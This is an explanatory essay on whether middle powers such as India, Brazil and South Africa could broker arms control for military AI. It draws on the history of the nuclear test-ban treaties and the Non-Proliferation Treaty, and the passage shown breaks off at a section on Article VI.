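# Can Middle Powers Broker Arms Control for Military AI? The Record of Nuclear, Landmine and Cluster-Munition Diplomacy

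## What is a middle power, and what does it mean to broker an arms treaty?

Arms control treaties are agreements between governments to limit or ban weapons. Governments that did not own the weapons have often helped write these treaties. In the 1960s, eight countries from outside both Cold War alliances sat with the superpowers and their allies in Geneva and pressed for changes to the draft Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted some of the changes, as the Brazilian diplomat Duarte (2017) recounts in *The role of Brazil in multilateral disarmament efforts*. In later decades, states of similar standing led the push for treaties against landmines and cluster munitions.

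Middle powers have had less success with artificial intelligence (AI). In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for negotiations on autonomous weapons systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. They wanted twenty-five days of talks in 2027, ending with a draft text (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The forum was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with 128 parties. Its November conference agreed to two more years of talks but did not commit to binding rules (ABC News, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*). States of this kind helped shape the rules for nuclear arms, but they have been unable to open negotiations on autonomous weapons. Whether India, Brazil or South Africa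 could do better depends partly on what kind of state they are and partly on what a broker does.

### Middle powers and non-aligned states

Scholars have never agreed on what makes a middle power. *A balancing act*, from the Dutch foreign-policy institute Clingendael, lists three tests: what a state possesses, what it can get done, and whether it behaves as people expect a middle power to behave. *The Asia-Pacific Security Lexicon* includes two more, a geographic one (power within one's own region) and a moral one, which holds that middle powers are "potentially wiser or more virtuous" than great powers or small states.

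Andrew Cooper, Richard Higgott and Kim Nossal proposed defining middle powers by their behaviour, as the states that look for multilateral solutions and push for compromise. *The concept of a middle power in international relations* (Jordaan, 2003) reports David Black's objection that this reasoning is circular. Analysts pick out middle powers by their conduct, find features that these states share, and then use those features to explain the conduct. This is a particular problem for the study of arms control. If a state must seek compromise to count as a middle power, the question of whether middle powers can broker compromises is partly answered before anyone has looked at a case.

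A middle power is a state with diplomatic influence beyond its region but without the military reach of the United States, China or Russia. The upper limit is blurry (one analyst includes France and Germany, which most people would find odd), but India, Brazil and South Africa all qualify.

Jordaan's own contribution was to divide middle powers into traditional and emerging ones. Traditional middle powers such as Canada, Australia and Norway are rich, stable democracies that became prominent during the Cold War and have little influence in their own regions. Emerging middle powers such as Brazil, Malaysia and South Africa became prominent after it. They are unequal societies and recent democracies, and they dominate their regions. Outsiders see both types as fairly neutral, Norway because it has few regional ambitions and Brazil because it speaks for a region. Jordaan excluded India, arguing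 that a non-Western nuclear power had strayed too far from the international order that middle powers help to stabilise.

That exclusion looks dated. Higgott (2026), one of the three scholars behind the behavioural test, now writes in a policy brief that the old picture of middle powers as good international citizens was "always overstated". He groups India, Brazil and South Africa with today's middle powers, and describes states that hedge by siding with Washington on one issue and with Moscow or Beijing on the next. India, for example, cooperates with the United States in the Indian Ocean and buys Russian oil. Hedging probably suits a go-between, who needs a hearing from both sides, better than a treaty campaigner, who has to tell at least one of those governments something it does not want to hear.

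Non-aligned states are a different set, made up of states that joined neither Cold War bloc. Their organisation, the Non-Aligned Movement, held its first summit in Belgrade in September 1961. Its membership criteria excluded states in any multilateral military alliance "concluded in the context of Great Power conflicts", according to *Non-Aligned Movement (NAM)*, a page by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). NTI lists 121 members.

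Middle powers and members of the Non-Aligned Movement are overlapping but different groups. Canada and Norway are middle powers but belong to NATO. Bhutan and Saint Lucia are members of the Movement, but nobody would credit them with diplomatic influence far beyond their regions. Sweden, Brazil and Mexico acted as non-aligned states in the Geneva talks of the 1960s but never joined the Movement.

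India has belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement from the start. Its prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, organised the Belgrade summit with Tito of Yugoslavia and Nasser of Egypt, according to Ancic (2017), *Belgrade, The 1961 Non-Aligned Conference*. India has since acquired nuclear weapons and remains outside the NPT. Brazil is one of the Movement's eighteen observers, but that status proves little about a state's independence, since China and Russia are also observers, according to *Observer Countries & Organizations*, a page by NAM CSSTC, the Movement's technical centre in Jakarta. South Africa, which had built and then destroyed a small nuclear arsenal, joined later. Its foreign minister told parliament in August 1994 that the country had joined since 10 May, the month after its first democratic election (Nzo (1994), *Speech by the Minister of Foreign Affairs, Mr Alfred Nzo*). It hosted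 the Movement's summit in Durban in 1998 and chaired the Movement from then until 2003, according to *Non-Aligned Movement*, a history by DIRCO, the South African foreign ministry.

### Mediators, coalition leaders, experts and holdouts

A broker is a state that helps other states reach an agreement. Brokering can involve different jobs, and a government may be good at one and bad at another.

A mediator looks for terms that rivals can both accept. A current example is the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons, where some states said the law requires "meaningful human control" and others said the human role depends on the circumstances. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote "context-appropriate human control and judgment" into the draft. Most states endorsed it, though India and Israel had reservations. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) describe the episode in *Artificial intelligence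 and international peace and security*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The Netherlands is a NATO member, so a mediator evidently does not have to be non-aligned.

A coalition leader stops waiting for the rivals and writes a treaty with the states that are willing. The 1997 landmine ban came about this way, through the Ottawa process, in which middle powers worked alongside campaign groups.

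An expert supplies knowledge that each side trusts more than the other's. The Netherlands and South Korea have tried something similar for military AI. They started a series of summits on its responsible use, and the first summit set up an independent commission. In September 2025, South Korea presented the commission's report, which offers non-binding guidance, at the UN Security Council.

A holdout refuses to consent to a treaty and, where the rules allow, blocks it for everyone else. Brazil shows how close this role can be to brokering. It proposed a zone free of nuclear weapons in Latin America, which the region's governments established through the Treaty of Tlatelolco. But under its military government, Brazil wanted to keep the right to nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as engineering works. It signed in 1967 but did not waive the conditions that kept the treaty from applying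 to it until 1994. The treaty let each signatory waive those conditions for itself, so Brazil's delay did not hold up its neighbours. Other treaties have had no such provision, which makes a single holdout matter much more.

### From mandate to entry into force

A treaty begins with a mandate, the decision that tells negotiators what to negotiate and by when. Governments fight hard over mandates because the wording settles how much they have conceded before the talks begin. In 2023 the CCW's parties told their expert group to formulate, "by consensus", elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). States could therefore spend three years discussing possible rules without conceding that the rules might become binding. The seven states' proposal would have removed that ambiguity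 by telling the group to negotiate a protocol, which is a treaty attached to the CCW. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee concerned, then proposed a slower version with fifteen days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

During negotiation, delegates go through a draft line by line. Negotiation ends with adoption, when the negotiating states fix the form and content of the text by voting, initialling it or signing it, as DIRCO's treaty glossary explains. Adoption does not oblige any state to join the treaty.

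States then sign the treaty. If it requires ratification, signing expresses a willingness to continue the process, and in the meantime the signatory must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. Ratification is the formal act by which a state consents to be bound, in many countries after a vote in parliament. The treaty becomes law between its parties when it enters into force, usually once a set number of states have ratified it. The whole process can take decades. Latin American governments began negotiating the Treaty of Tlatelolco in 1964 and signed it in 1967, and it reached full force across the region in 2002.

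Adoption is the point at which the voting rule matters most. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the treaty about how states make treaties, has a default for international conferences: two thirds of the states present and voting adopt the text, unless the same majority chooses another rule. The CCW works by consensus, under which nothing passes if any one participating state objects. (The word is looser elsewhere. NTI notes that the Non-Aligned Movement also decides by consensus and takes it to mean substantial agreement, short of unanimity.)

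A consensus rule formally gives small states the same power as large ones, since Panama can stop a text as surely as Russia can. But a veto is most useful to a government that is content with having no rules, because any state that wants something new needs the assent of every other party and has to soften the wording to get it. The expert group's argument over the word "lethal" shows the effect. Most states wanted to delete it from the description of the weapons under discussion, because a machine that maims people or wrecks buildings raises the same problems. China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few that insisted on keeping it. They would have lost a vote, but under consensus the group tried to agree on an extra sentence explaining that "lethal" does not exclude weapons that happen not to kill.

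If the CCW instead adopted treaties by the Vienna Convention's default, a two-thirds vote, and all 128 parties voted, 86 could adopt a text and 43 could block one. According to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a tally by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, 98 states supported a binding instrument halfway through the November conference. Some of them may not be CCW parties, but 98 is well above 86. The UN General Assembly does vote, and 163 countries backed a resolution on autonomous weapons there on 29 October 2026.

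Voting has a weakness too, since an outvoted government can decline to sign. A two-thirds rule lets smaller states control a treaty's wording but not the conduct of the states they outvote. This is the case for consensus. Duarte writes that Brazilian diplomacy aims at "universal, consensual understandings" because they can support strong and lasting commitments, and Brazil and its six partners did make their request inside the CCW, where one objection could block it. The drawback is that Russia or the United States can keep refusing, without consequence, for as long as the talks stay there.

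### Three kinds of military AI

Military AI means every military use of artificial intelligence, and a broker who made progress on one use might be no help with another.

Autonomous weapons are the military use of AI with the longest diplomatic record. The expert group has worked on them since 2017 and has a draft text, so a mediator has specific wording to work with. Governments still disagree about the definition, which would determine which of their own weapons a treaty covers. India, Japan and Singapore want it to cover only systems that perform all three steps of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, because they fear that a wider definition would include existing guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and most others reply that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" would narrow the talks too far.

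Targeting support is software that sifts intelligence and proposes targets, while a person decides whether to strike. Governments worry that it leaves so little time for that decision that the human check means little. Diplomats took up the subject late. When the UN secretary-general asked governments for their views on military AI other than autonomous weapons, 31 member states replied, compared with 73 for a similar request on autonomous weapons the year before. The General Assembly then scheduled three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for June 2026. Because there is no draft and few governments have settled positions, a mediator has little to do yet. A state that could explain how these systems work and fail would be more useful.

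Nuclear command and control is the system of people, sensors, communications and computers through which a government decides to use nuclear weapons and carries out that decision. In 2025 UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that only humans would make that decision. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so a coalition that went ahead without them would not change any nuclear command system. India, one of the nine, could make that commitment itself, while Brazil and South Africa could only ask others to make it.

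## How much did non-aligned states shape the nuclear test bans?

Like Brazil and South Africa today, the non-aligned governments of the 1950s had no nuclear weapons and could only appeal to the states that did. They first asked for an end to nuclear testing, and two worldwide treaties eventually followed. The 1963 treaty bans explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The 1996 treaty also bans underground explosions, but it has never entered into force. Non-aligned states campaigned for nine years before the 1963 ban but had little influence on its text. They had much more influence on the 1996 treaty, largely because Swedish seismologists had spent two decades working out how to monitor a ban. India came close to stopping the 1996 treaty.

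### Nehru's standstill proposal

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. The blast was much larger than its designers expected, and fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. On 2 April, Nehru told the Parliament of India (1954) that the new weapon's destructive range was "probably unascertainable". He called for a "standstill agreement" on test explosions, even if agreement on making and stockpiling the weapons had to wait. India's ambassador asked the United Nations to circulate the statement to its Disarmament Commission, but conceded in his letter that only the powers principally concerned could settle the matter.

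Disarmament talks at the time linked a halt to testing with agreement on production, stockpiles and inspectors. Nehru proposed dealing with testing separately. The superpowers largely ignored him, according to a book extract in The Wire. American officials did discuss the idea, and agreed unanimously that the United States should give up testing only in return for something of equal value. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to know whether anyone could detect a violation. In the British Parliament, the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, deflected a question by pointing out that Nehru's proposal covered only hydrogen bombs (Hansard, 1955).

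Pressure through the UN General Assembly had more effect, though it worked slowly and indirectly. Jacobson and Stein's *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966) is the best account, based on the negotiating records and interviews with many of the American participants. They write that in January 1958 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the US National Security Council that the country was suffering propaganda losses because of testing. He feared that the Assembly, where India had recently proposed a suspension, would soon condemn the tests. President Eisenhower's science adviser offered a study, and the resulting panel concluded that a test ban could work and that stopping soon would suit the United States.

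India contributed to Dulles's worry, but the Soviet Union did more to bring about talks. It unilaterally stopped testing at the end of March 1958, just after finishing a large test series. This put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive. Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva that summer to study how to detect tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then did not test from late 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961.

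UN General Assembly votes could not stop a government that was determined to test. In 1959, twenty-two African and Asian states proposed a resolution asking France not to test its first bomb in the Sahara. The Assembly passed a slightly modified version by 51 to 16, with 15 abstentions. The United States and Britain voted against it. France exploded the bomb there the following February.

### Eight newcomers in Geneva

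The disarmament committee of 1960 had five Western and five Eastern members and collapsed when the Soviet side walked out. In December 1961 the superpowers agreed on a successor, the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament (ENDC), and the General Assembly endorsed it. The new committee kept the ten old members, although France left its seat empty, and added Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). It first met in March 1962, with an American and a Soviet delegate as co-chairmen.

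The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union held the detailed talks on a test ban in a sub-committee that did not include the eight newcomers. Other delegations read the sub-committee's records and then asked questions or made suggestions in the full committee.

At the full committee's third session, San Thiago Dantas of Brazil argued that the nuclear powers should immediately suspend tests in the air and under water, since everyone agreed that instruments could detect them without inspectors. India's defence minister, Krishna Menon, made the same point two sessions later. The 1963 treaty did almost exactly this. But the idea predated Brazil's proposal. Eisenhower had offered Moscow a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959, and President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had made a similar offer in September 1961.

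Underground tests were the difficulty because seismometers record earthquakes as well as distant explosions. In 1962, scientists could usually detect an event but often could not tell whether a bomb had caused it. According to a joint American and British statement in the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on the period, this was why the two governments insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union. Inspectors would visit the site of a suspicious event and look for radioactive debris. Soviet delegates replied that each country's own instruments were good enough, and they suspected that inspectors would spy.

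The number of suspicious events depended on how many seismic stations there were and where. Richard Latter of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had worked this out for Congress in 1960. He assumed that inspectors would visit 30 per cent of the unidentified events.

| Monitoring stations | Unidentified events in the Soviet Union per year | Inspections there per year |
|---|---|---|
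| 21 in the Soviet Union, 15 in the United States and Britain | 53 | 16 |
| 25 in the Soviet Union, 15 in the United States and Britain | 20 | 6 |
| A worldwide network | 28 | 8 |

Four more seismic stations in the Soviet Union's earthquake zones would have cut the number of inspections from 16 to 6. A broker with some knowledge of seismology could therefore propose trading more stations for fewer inspections, and Sweden had that knowledge.

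### The joint memorandum of 16 April 1962

The eight worked together on a memorandum as the United States prepared to resume atmospheric tests. Ethiopia, India and Sweden drafted it, with Sweden contributing the technical knowledge and India mainly the legal ideas. The eight presented it on 16 April, ten days before the American tests were due to start.

Under their plan, existing observation posts, with new ones if necessary, would send data to an international commission of scientists, possibly from non-aligned countries. The commission would examine and report on any suspicious event. If it could not decide what had happened, it would consult the government concerned about further steps, which might include a site visit. The other parties would then draw their own conclusions. The Indian and Swedish delegations thought the only remedy for a violation was for the other side to resume testing,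 so the commission needed no power to punish.

The drafters deliberately left open whether a government had to let the scientists in. One sentence said parties "could invite" the commission to the site, while another required "speedy and full cooperation". An earlier draft had stated the duty to accept inspections more plainly, but Arthur Lall, India's ambassador, insisted on blurring it. Lall believed the vaguer wording placed the proposal more evenly between East and West. The Americans thought he had produced a "less intelligent document".

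The Soviet Union accepted the memorandum as a basis for negotiation and repeatedly quoted the words "could invite". According to United Nations records of the sub-committee, a Soviet delegate accused the West of violating the spirit and the letter of the proposal by reading compulsory inspection into it, and at the next meeting the British chairman asked whether Moscow meant that an invitation "may" or "will" be extended. American delegates maintained that the text did create a duty. The eight non-aligned states could have ended the argument, but the Ethiopian delegate announced on their behalf that the memorandum would have to stand by itself.

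This suited Washington. The U.S. Department of State's confidential *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*, sent in May 1962, reports that American diplomats had "carefully hedged" all their comments on the memorandum. They wanted to appear to be exploring it seriously without accepting any part that conflicted with their own position. They were pleased that the quarrel over its meaning had deterred the eight from explaining it, but they worried that Soviet delegates might stop insisting on invitations and produce a draft treaty along the lines the eight had suggested.

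The vague wording got both sides to discuss the same document, but it was vague on the one point that divided them, so they went on to argue over what it meant. The Soviet Union would probably have rejected a clear duty to accept inspectors, and the United States a clear right to refuse them. Still, the eight had gained some influence over the debate. The same telegram advised that any new American move should be "at least superficially" related to their proposals. In August 1962 the United States and Britain put forward two draft treaties. The comprehensive one relied more on national stations and included a scientific commission, as the eight had suggested, but kept inspections compulsory. The other left out underground tests. The Soviet Union rejected both drafts.

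### Three inspections or seven

In December 1962 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Kennedy offering two or three inspections a year. Soviet delegates had offered three in 1960 but later withdrew the offer. The United States had once asked for about twenty, but lowered its demand to between eight and ten, and in February 1963 to seven.

The quarrel over inspections was partly a misunderstanding. Khrushchev believed that Arthur Dean, the American ambassador in Geneva, had told a Soviet colleague that two to four on-site inspections a year would be enough. Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned eight to ten. Khrushchev later complained to a visiting American editor, Norman Cousins, that he had talked his ministers into accepting three and now looked foolish. Kennedy did not think the Senate would accept three.

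The governments were only four inspections a year apart, and several members of Congress had concluded from the 1960 hearings that an inspection had almost no chance of finding evidence. Swedish scientists were nearly as pessimistic. But the number had come to represent how much each government had conceded. The memorandum could not help resolve the dispute, because it contained no quota and no rule about who would decide when an inspection was necessary.

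In July 1963 the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests. Averell Harriman for the United States, Lord Hailsham for Britain and Andrei Gromyko for the Soviet Union met in Moscow and worked largely from the Western draft of August 1962. None of the eight non-aligned states took part in the talks. The negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July, and the foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. Each power could detect tests in the air, in space and under water with its own instruments, so the treaty set up no commission and provided for no inspections. More than a hundred other states signed it.

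The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union would probably have reached much the same treaty in 1963 without the non-aligned states. The West had twice proposed a ban that exempted underground tests before the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee first met in 1962, and the treaty became possible when Khrushchev accepted the idea in the summer of 1963. The committee's eight non-aligned members had wanted all testing to stop. In November 1962 the General Assembly recommended that, if the powers could not agree on a complete ban by the new year, they should prohibit tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, and suspend underground tests in the meantime. The treaty negotiated in Moscow included only the prohibition, and the nuclear powers went on to explode well over a thousand devices underground.

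### Swedish seismology

Underground tests would stay legal as long as governments could argue that nobody could identify them, and Sweden kept working on that problem. A United Nations report on the committee's work in 1965 lists a Swedish memorandum on international co-operation in detecting underground explosions. The report for 1966 lists another joint memorandum by the eight, this time on a comprehensive ban.

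In 1976 the committee's successor accepted Sweden's proposal to set up a Group of Scientific Experts. Swedes chaired it for the next twenty years, first Ulf Ericsson and then Ola Dahlman. Its members came from both blocs and from non-aligned countries. Because the group had no authority to negotiate a treaty, governments that opposed a ban could let it continue.

The experts had to design a system that turned recordings from many countries into a single list of events. Each station records the arrival time and strength of seismic signals and sends the data to an international centre. Analysts there match signals from the same event, use the differences in arrival time to calculate its location and depth, and send the results to every participating government. Many earthquakes happen deeper than anyone can drill, so their depth alone shows that they were not bombs. In the group's first large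 trial, in 1984, countries sent much of their data over the network that weather services already used. Swedish delegates had argued in 1962 that the control of a test ban should be an add-on to ordinary scientific work.

The group ran a second trial in 1991 and began a third in 1995, with an experimental data centre near Washington. Treaty negotiations were under way by then, and the negotiators adopted much of the group's design. The treaty's monitoring system has 50 primary seismic stations that transmit continuously and 120 auxiliary stations that supply data on request. Other stations detect sound waves in the sea and the air or sample the air for radioactive particles. The network has 337 planned facilities, including laboratories.

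Sweden's work on seismic monitoring was the most valuable thing any non-aligned state did for either treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union also had excellent seismologists, and a monitoring system would have been possible without Sweden. But the negotiators had about two and a half years and could hardly have designed and tested a worldwide network in that time.

The treaty also dealt with the question of inspections, which the eight had failed to resolve in 1962. Any party can request an inspection, and it goes ahead if 30 of the 51 members of an executive council vote for it. There is no yearly quota, and inspections do not depend on an invitation from the suspected state. The eight had wanted independent scientists to judge whether an event was a nuclear explosion, but the treaty leaves that judgement to governments, with the data centre supplying analysis.

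### From the 1991 conference to the Dutch chairman's text

Non-aligned diplomats also tried to amend the 1963 treaty into a complete ban. Under Article II, one third of the parties could require the three original powers to call an amendment conference. Mexico, Indonesia, Peru, Sri Lanka, Venezuela and Yugoslavia asked for one in 1988, and enough other parties supported them. Indonesia's foreign minister, Ali Alatas, chaired the conference, which met in New York in January 1991.

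The same article gave the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union a veto over any amendment, and the United States and Britain opposed this one. The conference voted 74 to 2, with 19 abstentions, to ask Alatas to continue consultations. It had no legal effect, though it forced both governments to defend continued testing in public.

The nuclear powers' own decisions produced the breakthrough. The Soviet Union announced a moratorium in 1991, France followed in 1992, and later that year Congress imposed one on the United States. In late 1993 the General Assembly unanimously asked the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum descended from the ENDC, to negotiate a comprehensive ban. *30 years later* (Hall, 2026) reports that talks began in January 1994 and moved faster after the parties to the NPT extended it indefinitely in 1995. Non-aligned states had real leverage then, because the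 nuclear powers wanted the extension and promised a test ban by 1996 as part of the bargain.

By the spring of 1996 the draft was still full of rival wordings in brackets. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the negotiations, wrote a clean text of his own in May and asked delegations to accept it as a whole. Many of the remaining disputes were between the big powers. China wanted a higher threshold for approving inspections than the United States did, and they compromised on 30 votes out of 51.

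### India's veto and the way round it

India had started the campaign in 1954, but in June 1996 its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the conference that India would not sign the treaty in its existing form. India objected that the text set no timetable for nuclear disarmament. It also objected that the treaty banned only explosions, so the established powers could go on improving their weapons through computer simulation and experiments that produced no nuclear blast. India had tested once, in 1974, and lacked the test data those powers had. Many non-aligned governments shared the complaint about disarmament, but few thought it was worth losing the treaty over.

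The third objection concerned entry into force. Britain, China and Russia refused to be bound unless India, Israel and Pakistan, which had nuclear programmes outside the NPT, were bound too. Ramaker's May draft required ratification by the countries that hosted certain monitoring stations, India among them. After India withdrew its stations from the network, Ramaker instead required ratification by the 44 states that had taken part in the conference's 1996 session and had nuclear power or research reactors according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. India could not leave this list, and regarded the change as an attempt to coerce it into joining.

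The conference worked by consensus, so India alone could block the text, which it did in August. It also refused to let the conference send the text to New York as its own work. Australia bypassed the veto by putting the identical text before the General Assembly as a national proposal. On 10 September 1996 the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against, and Cuba, Lebanon, Mauritius, Syria and Tanzania abstained. The treaty opened for signature two weeks later.

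The manoeuvre worked because nearly everyone, including all five recognised nuclear powers, already wanted the text. Australia, a middle power and an American ally, supplied the procedure and did not have to persuade the great powers. It could not change the clause on the 44 states, because amending the text would have reopened the bargain with Britain, China and Russia. India could no longer block the treaty's adoption, but any of the 44, including India, could still block its entry into force.

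### Why the 1996 treaty is still not in force

Nine of the 44 have used that veto, some for decades. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. Nearly all other states support the treaty. In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify, according to *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), a release from the CTBTO, the Vienna body that prepares for the treaty's entry into force.

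Negotiators wrote the entry-into-force clause so that no state with a nuclear programme could gain an advantage by staying out. The treaty has still not entered into force, so it does not fully bind any state. A lower threshold would have brought it into force long ago for most of the world, though perhaps without Britain, China or Russia.

Governments have nevertheless mostly behaved as if a ban existed. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. No other state has openly exploded a nuclear device since China's last test in July 1996. The treaty probably explains some of this restraint, although the United States had already stopped testing in 1992, before negotiations began.

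That restraint looks less secure in 2026. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which they deny (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). Explaining a vote against the annual resolution in support of the treaty, an American delegate said that the United States "is not currently pursuing CTBT ratification" (United Nations, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). At the same meeting Egypt, itself one of the nine, complained that the resolution did not acknowledge the nuclear powers' special responsibility to ratify. Robert Floyd, who heads the Vienna organisation, warned in November 2026 that a new test could have a domino effect, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*《全面禁止核试验条约》组织：恢复核试验可能引发“多米诺骨牌效应*, 2026).

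The monitoring network still operates and detected all six North Korean tests. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that the network now has money problems, which the European Union raised in August 2026. The network's analysts can locate a suspicious event and tell governments about it, but the organisation has no right under the treaty to send inspectors to the site until all 44 states have ratified.

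## What did non-aligned states win and lose in the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

The non-aligned states had leverage over the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it needed dozens of governments without nuclear weapons to promise never to build any. A ban on nuclear tests needed only the consent of the governments that were testing. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) presents American records from 1967 in which officials discuss the non-aligned governments' "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status". These governments won an article on disarmament talks, a promise of help with civilian nuclear energy and conferences to review progress, but not a deadline for disarmament or a promise that nobody would use nuclear weapons against them.

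### Ireland's resolution and the five principles

Ireland, a neutral country, began pressing for a treaty at the United Nations in 1958. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), a teaching text, explains that experts were then concerned about American plans to share nuclear weapons with West Germany and other NATO allies. Few people worried about countries like Iran or North Korea. In December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted Ireland's resolution, which called for an agreement under which nuclear powers would not hand over control of their weapons and other states would not make or acquire any. These promises later became Articles I and II of the NPT. The resolution did not ask the nuclear powers to give up any weapons they already had.

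The superpowers produced rival drafts in 1965, and both mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, the opening statement of aims that creates no duties. The eight non-aligned members of the Geneva committee wanted more. In November 1965 the General Assembly adopted their resolution 2028 by 93 votes to none. It set out five principles for the treaty:

- It should have no loopholes that would let nuclear weapons spread, directly or indirectly.
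- It should contain "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers.
- It should be a step towards general and complete disarmament, and towards nuclear disarmament in particular.
- It should have "acceptable and workable provisions" to make it effective.
- It should leave groups of states free to ban nuclear weapons from their own regions.

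The superpowers could vote for these principles because they were so general. According to the United Nations record, one delegate asked during the committee debate whether "workable provisions" meant inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Even so, the principles gave the non-aligned states a standard for judging later drafts, and Mexico soon used it.

### Mexico's amendments

On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts with a preamble and eight articles, according to the United Nations yearbook. They left the article on inspections blank because they could not yet agree on it. The drafts already included an article on civilian nuclear energy, which the Americans had wanted to keep in reserve as a concession until Soviet negotiators persuaded them to include it. The drafts still mentioned disarmament only in the preamble.

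Jorge Castañeda, Mexico's ambassador to the committee, called the draft satisfactory on the whole but said it lacked the "acceptable balance" that resolution 2028 called for. On 19 September he proposed a stronger article on nuclear energy and three new articles on disarmament talks, regional nuclear-weapon-free zones and peaceful nuclear explosions.

Mexico's intervention changed the treaty. On 22 September the acting head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Archibald Alexander, sent the secretary of state a report that his staff had written before they could consider the Mexican proposals. The report advised keeping disarmament in the preamble because an article on it would raise the question of verification and "would be non-negotiable". Two months later the State Department accepted a disarmament article.

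The superpowers rewrote most of Mexico's proposals, but accepted Sweden's later and smaller ones almost unchanged:

| What the smaller states asked for | What the 1968 treaty contains |
|---|---|
| Mexico: advanced countries have a "duty" to help others develop nuclear energy | Article IV: they "shall also co-operate in contributing" |
| Mexico: nuclear powers provide peaceful explosions through international bodies, as cheaply as possible | Article V, which nobody has ever used |
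| Mexico: nuclear powers negotiate "with all speed and perseverance" | Article VI: all parties negotiate "in good faith" |
| Mexico: talks aim at a test ban, an end to production and the elimination of stockpiles | Article VI: "effective measures", with no list |
| Mexico: states may create regional nuclear-weapon-free zones | Article VII, in substance as Mexico wanted |
| Sweden: an end to the arms race "at an early date", and *nuclear* disarmament | Article VI: both accepted |
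| Sweden: a reference to a complete test ban | Preamble: accepted, with a small change in wording |

The two chief negotiators, Adrian Fisher for the United States and Alexei Roshchin for the Soviet Union, agreed that "duty" was unacceptable. Under Mexico's text, which appears in a US State Department cable, countries able to help would have had a duty to contribute "according to their ability", and poorer countries could have accused them of failing in it. The American delegation also objected to "all speed", fearing that other governments might use the phrase at review conferences to accuse the nuclear powers of breaking their word.

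Fisher also opposed a list of measures, since Washington and Moscow would never agree on one. He warned that the United States would have great difficulty supporting abolishing nuclear weapons before general disarmament, because the West relied on them to offset larger Soviet conventional forces. Roshchin was more relaxed about a disarmament article. "We will be negotiating here for many years", he remarked, and he saw no harm in admitting as much in the treaty.

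The phrase "effective measures" came from a dispute over whether the article should mention verification. The United States wanted the word included, but the Soviet Union thought it would make other governments suspicious, when one purpose of the article was "to make points" with them. The United States settled for "effective", which it took to cover verification.

### Sweden's additions

Alva Myrdal, the Swedish delegate, complained in February 1968 that the superpowers' new draft was much weaker than Mexico's, but her own amendments were modest. The State Department was pleased with their "moderation and reasonableness", and told its delegation that the main reason for accepting them was to win non-aligned support. Moscow agreed to the amendments in March.

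It also stopped insisting on a single review conference, to be held five years after the treaty took effect. The final text lets a majority of parties call another every five years. Sweden shares the credit for this with Japan, Italy and Romania, which had also pressed for regular reviews. Japan's foreign minister had told American officials in May 1967 that without a commitment to disarm it would be hard to persuade countries to join. Washington therefore heard much the same complaint from an ally as from the non-aligned states, and it is hard to say which worried American officials more.

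### How weak is Article VI?

Under Article VI, each party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures relating to" ending the nuclear arms race at an early date and to nuclear disarmament. They must also negotiate a treaty on general and complete disarmament, which would abolish most non-nuclear weapons and armed forces.

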